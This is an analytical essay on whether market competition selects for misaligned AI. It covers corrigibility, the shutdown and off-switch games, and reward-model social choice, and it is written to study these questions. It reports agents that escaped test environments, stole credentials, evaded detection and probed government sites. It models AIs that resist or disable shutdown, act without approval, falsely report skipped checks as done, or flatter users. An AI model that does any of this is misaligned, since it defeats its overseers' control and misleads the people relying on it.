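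One of his examples compares two instructions. A responsible company tells its AI not to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when nobody is looking. It may seldom do so, but whenever breaking the law is profitable, its company gains an advantage over the other. In another example, one AI is easy to turn off, and another has become so important to a company's daily work that turning it off would be very disruptive. The second is more likely to be running in a year, even if it did nothing deliberate to protect itself.

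Biologists have explained much of why animals help one another. Some animals help those who are likely to return the favour, and many help relatives, who carry the same genes. Hendrycks argues that neither mechanism would protect people from far more capable AIs. Such AIs would gain little from human favours, and their closest relatives would be other AIs. An AI that was generous to other AIs but indifferent to humans would still count as selfish in his sense.

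This definition makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative. Hendrycks says that an AI which automates a task and puts someone out of work is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, spreadsheets that replaced bookkeepers were selfish too. If "selfish" means little more than "good at spreading", then selection favours selfish AIs more or less by definition. The frightening conclusion follows only if the AIs that spread best also do people serious harm.

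Whether this is true depends on quantities that a verbal argument doesn't specify. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions without a formal model, even though biology and economics have many formal models of selection.

Even a very simple model helps with the example of the two instructions. Suppose that AIs which cheat allow their companies to grow 2% a month faster, but that a company loses half its business if somebody catches its AI cheating. With a monthly chance of detection d, cheating companies as a group grow faster than honest ones by

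0.02 − 0.5d.

Cheating spreads if d is below 4% and dies out if d is above 4%. So Hendrycks's story about the law is right for offences that are hard to detect or carry small penalties, and wrong for others. In the model, who bears the harm also matters, because cheated customers may notice and leave, while people who breathe a factory's fumes have no business to take elsewhere.

### Breeding or running wild

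In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many gentle, obedient animals. Dogs that bit people were less likely to have puppies, because their owners killed them or kept them from mating. The conditions don't depend on who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of starting from the minimal definition, which covers breeding, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

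Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, while AI systems are fully domesticated, because companies decide which models to train, copy and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making altered copies of itself. AI development also differs from natural evolution in that engineers make large changes on purpose, with some idea of what will happen, and companies freely borrow ideas from one another, so the family tree of AI models is tangled. Boudry and Friederich add that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition, because passengers and regulators wanted safety.

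Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding in an appendix, where he replies that the people who choose AIs are themselves under pressure. A manager who prefers the more cautious of two AIs may have to buy the other because competitors have bought it. Such choices are deliberate, but competition largely determines them, and Hendrycks concludes that on this view nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

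Both sides are partly right, as dog breeding shows. Breeders have little use for a dog that attacks its owner, but some have wanted dogs that attack other people. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention fighting breeds and warn that a domesticated AI need not be safe. In a market where companies choose their AIs freely, we should therefore expect selection for AIs that serve their principals well, which is close to selection for intent alignment. We should not expect selection for AIs that protect third parties unless laws or customers make harming them expensive. The haulage AIs that stretched their service gaps all served their principals well in this sense.

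Owners can also select only for traits they notice. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry's reply in Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), welcomes the distinction as close to his own, but the two sides disagree about how safe breeding is. According to Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, Müller and colleagues object that as AIs become more complex, people will be able to judge them only by their outward behaviour. Boudry answers that this was true of all breeding until recently. Farmers improved their animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

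But a capable AI, unlike a cow at a cattle show, might behave differently while being judged because it understands what the judges want. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is fair, but variation in training could produce the first few selfish AIs, and the question is then whether their selfishness would spread.

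Suppose a hundred AIs inspect lorries. Ninety do every check, eight skip some and leave gaps in their reports, and two skip some and report them as done. Buyers who read the reports will get rid of the eight. This alone gives the two liars no advantage over the ninety that do every check. But an AI that skips checks finishes sooner and costs less to run, so if nobody re-examines the lorries, the liars will look like the best value and buyers will copy them. Deception then spreads because it saves money, even if no AI wants to survive. Occasionally inspecting the lorries' brakes would reverse the liars' advantage.

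Boudry also doubts more generally that AIs will be selfish. A moth whose wings mimic a predator's eyes has that pattern because moths with it left more offspring. When a language model produces a falsehood, he argues, whether anyone believes it has no effect on the model's future copies, so the model only appears to deceive. This seems too strong for a commercial market. If customers renew contracts for AIs that give them pleasing reports, a model's continued use does depend on whether customers believe its reports. His claim that such a model need not have drives like an animal's is more plausible.

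Boudry and Friederich disagree less with Hendrycks about AIs that copy themselves without permission, which they call feral. They agree with him that many generations of open competition among feral AIs could produce ones that resist being turned off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and expects that people would need domesticated AIs to hunt down any feral ones.

Readers who commented on Boudry's essay thought he was underestimating how close feral evolution is. They cited an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One commenter said the agent stole credentials and set up a series of short-lived environments to avoid detection. Such an escape shows that developers' control over AI can fail, but it is still far from feral evolution, which would require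 escaped AIs to make varied copies that survived and competed over many generations.

### Experiments with populations of models

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes a small-scale experiment in selection among language model agents. Players took turns giving away part of what they had, and the recipient got double the amount given. A group gets rich if everyone gives, but each player does best by receiving and giving nothing. After each generation, the richer half of the players survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative and ended up richer than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. Results varied between runs of the same model, so a group's early luck could affect where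 it ended up.

So selection by wealth within a group did not always produce stinginess. But each group contained only one model, so we cannot tell from the experiment which model would have taken over a mixed population. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) mixed models in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Their models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, and successful players multiplied. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished betrayal. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile populations, where they did very badly. Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving. Similarly, some conditional principles outlasted simple altruism in Chassang's farms.

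All three experiments suggest that repeated dealings can sustain conditional cooperation, though the first two used models that are now old. They are weaker evidence against Hendrycks's worry about how AIs treat people. In the two games, the AIs cooperated with players who could reciprocate or retaliate. The humans in Chassang's model only receive beer, so they are closer to people who have nothing left to trade.

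### Can any values win?

By one argument, competition need not change what AIs value. An AI that cares only about how people will live in a hundred years has good reason to act until then as a purely acquisitive AI would, since the more it owns at the end, the more it can do for them. It can copy the acquisitive AI's investments, prices and pace of expansion. The two will then grow at the same rate, so selection won't favor either. On this view, competition selects against impatience but not against people's hopes for the distant future. Similarly, in Blume and Easley's theorem, the discount factor affects survival but what the spending is for does not.

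Most AIs in a market, however, will work for people, who usually want to spend some of their wealth now. If the owner of an AI-run fund takes out 5% of its value each year to live on, a faithful AI will let them. A rival fund with the same returns whose owner takes out nothing will grow 5 percentage points a year faster, and could go from 1% of their combined wealth to half in about 92 years. An intent-aligned AI acts on its principal's impatience as well as their other wishes, so an AI that has no one to pay has an advantage over it.

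Helping people along the way has a similar cost, which depends on the form the help takes. Suppose that capital earns 10% a year and that one group of AIs gives a tenth of its earnings to humans. The group grows at 9% while its rivals grow at 10%. If it starts with 99% of the market, it will still have half after 460 years. If it gives away half of its earnings instead, its share will fall to half in 92 years. These periods shorten as growth speeds up. If capital doubled every month, a group giving away a tenth of its earnings would fall to half the market in about five and a half years.

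Giving people a fixed amount each year costs an AI far less over time than giving them a fixed share of its wealth. Suppose an AI with 100 units of capital wants to give people 1 unit a year forever. At a return of 10%, it can set aside 10 units, pay people out of the income and invest the other 90 exactly as its rivals do. It will always be nine-tenths as large as a rival that started with 100 and gives nothing, and selection will never drive it out. So competition does not by itself make humans poor, as long as some AIs want to support them and nobody can seize the fund. But humans would get a shrinking fraction of a growing economy and gradually lose influence as a result.

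Patience does not help an AI whose values rule out the winning strategy. An AI that refuses to lie cannot lie for a century and then become honest without giving up its commitment to honesty, so it will fall behind if lying gives its competitors an advantage. The argument that any values can win therefore holds for aims about the far future, such as a rich and happy population in a hundred years, but not for rules about how to behave in the meantime. Much of what people want from AI falls under such rules, including that it keep its promises, obey the law and tell them what it is doing.

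Copying the winner can also be harder for an AI that cares what its successors will be like. Developers and AIs will keep replacing old models with new ones, and each new model may have different aims. An AI that wants its aims to last has to check its successors, while one that is content with any powerful successor can skip this. Suppose that each new generation of AI doubles a company's capital. If a generation takes twelve months and checking adds one more month, companies that don't check will need about 86 years to grow from 1% of the market to half. If a generation takes two weeks and checking adds one more week, they will need about 40 weeks.

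## Does corrigibility survive among competing AI systems?

Stopping when told to, like some other rules of conduct, can put an AI at a disadvantage against its rivals. This behavior is also hard to build into an AI that has no rivals, and most of the theory of corrigibility is about that simpler case.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues described the problem of corrigibility using a shutdown button. An AI should shut down when people press the button, should not prevent them from pressing it or cause them to, and should otherwise do its job well.

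Suppose a haulage AI expects to score 100 points for next year's deliveries if it keeps running, and 0 if its owner shuts it down. A 10% chance that the owner will press the shutdown button lowers its expected score by 10 points, so the AI would give up as many as 10 points to disable the button. Designers could offset this by awarding the AI points for shutting down. If they award 120, it gains 20 from a shutdown and might provoke its owner into pressing the button. If they award exactly 100, it has no reason to disable the button or provoke its owner, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. It would leave a loose wire in the button unrepaired if fixing it would lower its score by even 1 point. "Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) examines this approach, called utility indifference, and finds that it gives an AI no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour or pass it on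 to its successors.

Elliott Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that agents meeting some seemingly reasonable conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something they value to do so. Patience makes this worse. An AI that scores 1 a week and weights each week at 90% of the one before values its whole future at 10. If it weights each week at 99% of the one before, it values its future at 100 and will give up as much as ten times more to protect it. Since competition tends to favour patience, it may also favour the AIs that are hardest to switch off. Thornley and colleagues have proposed training AIs to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an AI would still prefer some ways of spending a year to others, but it would not give anything up to run for two years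 instead of one.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a reason for an AI to leave the switch alone, which is that it may be unsure what its principal wants. The AI has a plan that is worth U to a human, but does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Whatever happens, the AI and the human get the same payoff. If the human knows U and never makes a mistake, they will approve the plan only when U is positive. The AI's expected payoffs are

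- act: E[U]
- switch off: 0
- wait: E[max(U, 0)].

Because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting is never worse. It is strictly better if the plan could turn out either good or bad. Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 10. Acting is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the human blocks the plan whenever it would lead to a loss.

Real overseers make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, which is less than 4 once e exceeds 30%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a smoother version of this idea, in which the human approves the plan with probability

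1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms and β measures how error-prone the human is. With β = 1, the human approves a plan worth −1 about 27% of the time. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that if the AI's belief about U is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it does at least as well by waiting exactly when

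|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Here is one way to derive this. Acting and waiting have different results only when the human blocks the plan. For any size u, compare the chance that the human blocks a plan worth +u with the chance that they block one worth −u. By the AI's estimate, the ratio of these chances is

exp(2μu/σ² − u/β).

The term 2μu/σ² reflects the AI's belief that gains are more likely than losses, and the term u/β reflects the human's tendency to block losses more often than gains. When μ = σ²/(2β), the two terms cancel for every u, so blocked gains and blocked losses balance. When μ is larger, the human would block too many good plans, and the AI does better by acting. When μ is negative, a similar argument applies to the choice between waiting and switching off.

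With σ = 1 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so an AI that expects its plan to be worth 0.4 waits and one that expects 0.6 acts. If experience reduces σ to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.125, and the AI that expects 0.4 now acts too. An AI therefore becomes less willing to defer as it grows more confident, unless its overseer also makes fewer mistakes.

### Two AIs under one manager

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several AIs with one human overseer. They call an AI individually corrigible if, when all the others are switched off, it does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching itself off. They call a group corrigible if it is a Nash equilibrium for every AI to wait, and if there is no equilibrium in which some AI does better by acting or switching itself off than it would by waiting. They leave aside equilibria in which an AI chooses at random.

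Agrawal and colleagues prove that when the values of AIs' plans simply add up, a group of any size is corrigible exactly when each of its members is. For example, one AI might plan lorry routes while another orders office stationery. Whatever the stationery AI does changes the route planner's expected payoff by the same amount whether the route planner acts, waits or switches off, so the route planner's best choice is the same as if it were alone. A developer could therefore safely test such AIs one at a time.

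This no longer holds when one plan affects the value of the other. Each AI then decides based on its plan's marginal contribution, which is the difference the plan makes given what the other AI does. Suppose two plans are worth an extra 0.15 if both go ahead. With σ = β = 1, an AI that expects 0.4 from its own plan waits when it is alone. If the other AI is going to act, the plan adds 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the AI acts. The bonus can also make an AI wait instead of switching itself off. An AI that expects −0.6 switches itself off when alone but waits if the other acts, because its plan then adds −0.45.

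In a fuller example, a firm runs two advertising campaigns, each with its own AI, and one marketing manager can stop either AI. Each AI expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, campaign 1 gets 40% of the budget and campaign 2 gets 60%. If the other AI were switched off, each would expect 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching immediately, so each is corrigible on its own, but only barely.

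When both are running, the only equilibrium is for both to launch without permission. If AI 1 waits, the manager may mistakenly run campaign 2 alone, which AI 1 expects would lose money. AI 1 therefore expects slightly more from launching (0.41) than from waiting (0.39). Once AI 1 launches, AI 2 also expects more from launching (0.10) than from waiting (0.03). When both launch, AI 1 expects −0.10 and AI 2 expects 0.10, although each would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited.

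These AIs have the same owner and do not compete for customers, so only the one-decider assumption fails here. The result depends on the manager making mistakes, because waiting could never be worse than launching if the manager always picked the best option available. The AIs also choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. If they could compare evidence, they might stop disagreeing about which campaign is good, but Agrawal and colleagues leave communication to future work.

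### Rivals in a race

Another version of the paper includes a case where the AIs' interests differ. Two countries' AIs detect a threat to undersea cables, and each can act, wait for its government's decision or switch off. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the AI choosing the row.

| | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
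| Wait | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| Switch off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the other AI is off, waiting yields 5 and acting yields 4, so each AI is individually corrigible. If the other waits, waiting yields 6 and acting yields 4, so both waiting is an equilibrium. But if the other acts, acting yields 3 and waiting yields only 2, so both acting is also an equilibrium, even though each AI then gets 3 instead of 6. Because of this second equilibrium, the pair is not corrigible as a group.

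Whether each AI waits depends on how much it trusts the other to wait. If it thinks the other will act with probability p, it expects a payoff of 6 − 4p from waiting and 4 − p from acting, so it should wait as long as p is below two-thirds. A hotline that let each government check what the other was doing might be enough to keep both AIs waiting.

The payoff for acting while the other waits could rise from 4 to 7, perhaps because whoever acts alone can secure the cables for its own country. Acting would then pay 1 more than waiting whatever the other did (7 against 6 if the other waited, 3 against 2 if it acted), so waiting would no longer be an equilibrium. The hotline would no longer help, because each AI would do better by acting even if it were certain that the other would wait. Yet both AIs would still pass a test with the other switched off, where waiting pays 5 and acting pays 4. A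 penalty of more than 1 for acting without approval would make waiting the best choice again. A regulator could impose this penalty on two firms more easily than anyone could on two countries.

Agrawal and colleagues note that their theorems do not directly cover the cable example. The theorems assume that all the AIs and the human receive the same payoff, even if they disagree about what it will be. Rival firms do not share a payoff, because when one wins a contract, the other loses it.

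We can see how much this matters by turning the earlier plan into a delivery contract that two haulage companies want. The company that gets it has a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 10. Each company's AI can accept at once or ask its owner, who knows whether the contract is a good one. If only one AI accepts at once, its company gets the contract. If both accept at once, or if both ask and their owners approve, each company has an even chance of getting it.

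With no rival, asking is worth 7 and accepting at once is worth 4. With a rival that asks, asking is worth only 3.5, while accepting at once is still worth 4. With a rival that accepts at once, asking is worth nothing and accepting at once is worth 2. Each AI therefore does better by accepting at once, whatever the other does, and each company expects 2 instead of the 3.5 it would expect if both AIs asked. The owners never make mistakes, which would be enough to make waiting safe with shared payoffs, but here their answer comes too late to be useful. Each owner, seeing what the rival does, would tell the AI not to ask, so the AIs are not defying their owners by accepting at once.

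### Two stronger guarantees

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies an AI that defends a computer network and can ask a human what to do about an attacker. If the human shares the defender's interests, always chooses correctly and sees the attacker's move before answering, the defender gains by asking whenever it is uncertain about the relevant payoffs. This remains true with several attackers. If the human answers at random, the defender never does better by asking than by deciding for itself.

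This result doesn't require a single decision-maker or payoffs shared with the opponent. But the human has to see the attack and respond in time, and the model assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the human. In the contract example, the owners knew the right answer but couldn't give it soon enough.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also modelled two AIs that share a human supervisor. In one set of games, the AIs were unsure whether each one's best action depended on what the other did. Under some conditions, an AI became less willing to accept supervision as the supervisor became more rational. A more rational supervisor may therefore not make a group of AIs more corrigible, although we can't tell from a few small games how often this would happen.

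Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an AI whose deference does not depend on uncertainty. It has separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, and its designers weight them so that earlier ones take priority. For instance, if the AI loses 100 points by acting without approval and can gain at most 90 on the other scores, it does better by deferring, however confident it is. Nayebi proves that an AI which maximises the weighted total always defers. If it has to learn the scores from data and gets them slightly wrong, the probability of a violation stays below a limit that rises with the size of the errors.

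In the contract example, this AI would ask its owner even if a rival were about to accept. Its company would avoid the bad contracts but lose the good ones to the rival. The owner would then have a reason to buy an AI that gives less weight to deference. Nayebi's design doesn't prevent that purchase, although it does prevent the AI itself from giving up deference for profit.

The guarantees also rely on conditions that a market may not meet. The model has one assistant and one human. Any AI the assistant creates must inherit its values, but this does not cover AIs it hires from other companies. To prove that the human benefits overall, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever they expect harm. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI, such as one altered by a hacker, will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited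 number of steps are feasible.

### The people who hold the switch

People can stop a corrigible AI, but competition can remove their reason to do so. For example, a company might discover that the route-planning AI it sells to hauliers underestimates brake wear. Withdrawing it would cost the company 100 in profit. If hauliers had no alternative, withdrawal would also prevent crashes that would cost other people 500, so it would be worthwhile for society. But if nine in ten hauliers switched to a rival's AI with the same fault, withdrawal would prevent only 50 of those losses, and even a company that cared about strangers' losses as much as its own profits would go on selling. If every supplier reasoned this way, none would stop, although they could prevent all these crashes by stopping together.

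If the rival products all use the same base model, however, its developer could stop them all at once, and hauliers could not escape the withdrawal by changing supplier. A market that depends on few base models is therefore easier to switch off, but one company's decision would disrupt many more businesses.

OpenAI did stop some of its own work in 2026. On 20 September, one of its agents was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training task. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the network's filtering and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October, according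 to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI's pause in training after its agents probed US government sites was its second in three months, reports Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The first followed its agent's attack on Hugging Face. Under procedures described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately. A rule like this gives people less opportunity to weigh the danger against a rival's progress during an incident.

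OpenAI stopped despite having close competitors, including Google, which began releasing Gemini 4 Argon during the pause. OpenAI has said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. The setback was probably small. At the recent rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, eleven days amount to about 0.6 points, and OpenAI was roughly level with the leader by mid-November.

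The pause is weaker evidence of whether a company would withdraw a profitable product. OpenAI had stopped developing future models, and Fortune reported that work on customer-facing products continued during the earlier halt. Customers had little reason to leave. Lawmakers and experts were already pressing the laboratories to slow down, so carrying on might have damaged the company more than stopping did. The fault was also in OpenAI's own network, so the company could deal with it alone, unlike a company whose rivals sell products with the same fault.

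A pause of a year would be a much harder test. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a joint pause with rival laboratories (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Governments could also hold a switch, and they would not lose customers by using it. American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). But a government may also see itself as a competitor. Condon reports that President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China and he wanted it to stay there.

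### What each result needs

The difficulty that Soares et al. and Thornley identified does not depend on any of the three assumptions. A haulage AI can have a reason to resist being switched off regardless of how many rivals it has.

The off-switch game's argument for waiting relies on the one-decider assumption, except where other AIs' actions do not change what an AI gains by waiting, as with additive payoffs. The defender in Dable-Heath and colleagues' model does not need this assumption if its overseer is fast and well informed. Nayebi's AI would also defer regardless of what its rivals did, but its deference alone would not determine what happened in the market.

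All these arguments for deference assume that the AI knows whose decision to wait for. An AI that allocates a river's water between a city and farmers may not know this. If either side can switch it off, each has a veto over the other's water supply. If both must agree to switch it off, one side can keep it running while the AI harms the other. Agrawal and colleagues leave cases with several principals to future work and expect them to be harder.

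Over time, the same arguments also depend on the no-selection assumption. In the off-switch game, an AI defers because it is uncertain, and in Nayebi's design it defers because its objective gives deference a high weight. Buyers who find approvals slow will prefer AIs that are more confident or give deference less weight, and developers will have a reason to supply them.

Corrigibility in individual AIs is still useful in a market, because a regulator who orders a recall needs AIs that will stop. The theorem about additive payoffs also helps developers identify when they can test AIs separately. Where AIs do affect one another, Agrawal and colleagues suggest changing the incentives so that AIs benefit from waiting. In the contract example, the customer could collect offers until noon and then choose at random among the companies that had made one. An AI could ask its owner for approval at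 ten without losing its chance at the contract. If the rival asked too, asking would be worth 3.5 and accepting without approval only 0.5, because a company that skipped the check would be left with all the bad contracts. If the rival accepted without approval, asking would still be worth 3.5 and accepting without approval would be worth 2, so both AIs would ask without any retraining.

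## Whose preferences do reward models learn in a market?

When a haulage AI waits for its owner's approval, it is clear whose judgement counts. This is less clear for a language model, because developers train it on the judgements of many people, who may disagree. Developers in a market also have a commercial reason to favour the judgements of people who might otherwise switch to a rival.

### From comparisons to a score

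Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same request, with a rater picking the better of the two. Each answer gets a single score, r, and most developers assume the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, under which a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Training adjusts the scores until the formula's probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

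Suppose the owner of a haulage company asks a chatbot about a bad plan to double the fleet. One answer praises the plan, and the other warns that it will lose money. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, the formula fits when that answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the warning.

When developers train the chatbot on these scores, they usually add a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If it used to give the two answers equally often, the ideal result of this training is a chatbot that flatters with odds of

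1.5^β to 1,

where β is the strength of the optimisation. At β = 1 the chatbot flatters 60% of the time, in proportion to the raters' choices. At β = 5 it flatters 88% of the time, and at β = 10, 98%. Full optimisation gives everyone the flattering answer, including people who, like 40% of the raters, would rather have had the warning.

A sycophantic model tends to agree with users or praise them even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested how often reward models encourage this. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score,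 agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

### One score for many people

The 60% in the fleet example could have two explanations. All the raters might have the same mild preference for the flattering answer and choose a little inconsistently, or 60% of them might always want flattery while 40% always want the warning. The fitted gap is 0.41 in both cases, but one score describes what everyone wants only in the first. Reading the score that way therefore relies on the one-principal assumption. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard methods treat raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise.

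Asking each rater about the same pair twice would distinguish the two cases. Erratic raters would repeat their first choice only 52% of the time, while divided raters would always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues describe similar results showing that, under certain conditions, a second comparison from each person is enough to identify the types of rater in a population.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Suppose six raters each gain 1 from the flattering answer, while four each lose 5 because they would act on it. The flattering answer wins by six votes to four, even though it leaves the group 14 worse off. One person's repeated choices can reveal how strongly they feel, because people choose less consistently between things they value about equally. But *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that developers may have only one comparison from each of many unlabelled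 users, so they cannot sort the users into groups and estimate scores for each group.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, helps explain what a reward model does when raters disagree. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 55% of raters rank praise first, a mild answer second and a blunt warning last, while 45% rank the mild answer first, the warning second and praise last. Praise gets 55% against each alternative. The mild answer gets 45% against praise and 100% against the warning, an average of 72.5%, so it receives the highest score even though most raters prefer praise.

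If the developers had left out the blunt warning, which no rater ranked first, praise would have won by 55 to 45. The result depends partly on which answers a model generates for comparison. Halpern and colleagues discuss a related problem: adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores of the others. They also describe a proof that a reward model which scores all answers with one limited set of parameters can give a higher score to an answer that every rater thinks is worse. This can happen because the parameters that best fit the other comparisons may get this one wrong.

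Some newer methods do not give each answer a single score. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that, on average, does at least as well as any other mixture in a head-to-head vote. This helps when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no ranking can represent such a cycle. But when a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, the method always gives that answer, so it would not help the 40% who want a warning about the fleet.

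### Raters who misreport

People who know that their ratings will shape a model may also have a reason to lie. For example, five raters might want answers of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 words, and a developer might train the model to write answers of the average length they report. Honest reports would average 200 words, but the rater who wants 300 can raise the average to 300 by claiming to want 800.

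*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. It shows that existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof, and that one dishonest rater can make the result of one of these methods almost arbitrarily bad. It also proves that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case.

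The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. In this setting, the theorem implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. For example, suppose a method follows the first of ten raters, who values option A at 1 and option B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method chooses A, which has an average value of 0.1, although B averages 0.999. If a method always chooses between the same two options, both may be worthless to everybody.

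The theorem covers all possible preferences, so methods can do better when preferences have more structure. In the answer-length example, the developer could use the median, which stays at 200 however much the fifth rater exaggerates. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on medians that is approximately strategyproof if the model can adjust each relevant feature of its behaviour independently. As raters and data increase, its results also approach the best possible average welfare.

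Research on assistance games, in which an AI infers people's goals from what they do, has reached similar conclusions. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) applies a theorem by Allan Gibbard to an AI that learns from several people's demonstrations. If the demonstrations matter little compared with what the AI does afterwards, only trivial arrangements, such as letting one person decide, are safe from manipulation. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found that this limit can be avoided when people earn enough of the total reward through their own work. For example, a farmer who waters her own fields for a season before an AI takes over would lose part of her harvest if she pretended to grow a crop that needs more water. People give up nothing when they click a thumbs-up button, so this kind of feedback doesn't have the same protection against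 manipulation.

### When the market chooses the target

All these methods assume that a developer wants to combine people's preferences fairly or well. A company with competitors also has to keep its users. Competition may therefore lead it to train its reward model to favor whatever predicts that users will stay, such as high ratings, long conversations or renewed subscriptions.

Competition can help people whose preferences would be outweighed in a single reward model. Suppose 60% of users choose a flattering chatbot when they can and 40% choose a candid one, and that companies selling the same type share its users equally. With two companies, both will sell flattering chatbots, because one that switched to a candid chatbot would have 40% of the market instead of 50%. With three, two will sell flattering chatbots and get 30% each, while the third will sell a candid one and get 40%, and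 none of them can gain by switching. Under some conditions, users can even benefit from competing models that are all misaligned.

But adding a model to a market can make users worse off on average. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with two platforms that each pick a model to offer. Half the users get a value of 0.90 from model 1 and 0.85 from model 2, while the other half get 0.35 and 0.80. Each platform earns its share of users multiplied by the value they receive. The platforms choose different models, and users get 0.85 on average. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it, and the average falls to 0.84.

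A third model worth 0.91 to the first half of users and 0.77 to the second half would have this effect. A platform that kept model 2 would have only the second half of users and earn 0.40. If it adopted the new model, it would get half of all users and earn 0.42. The second half would then lose the model that suited them best.

Users in this example always choose the best option on offer for them, but real users often have to judge advice before they know how it will turn out. The haulage owner might give the flattering answer five stars and go bankrupt two years later. A company that trains its chatbot on immediate ratings will teach it to flatter. The company may teach it to warn customers instead if it waits to see which of them renew, but waiting is slow, and many answers never produce a result that anyone can trace back to them.

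People who don't use an AI system may also bear the consequences of its output. LaCroix distinguishes those who design, own or use a system from those it only affects. Someone who shares an exciting false story may be pleased with the AI that wrote it, but the people the story misleads have no say in the AI's reward.

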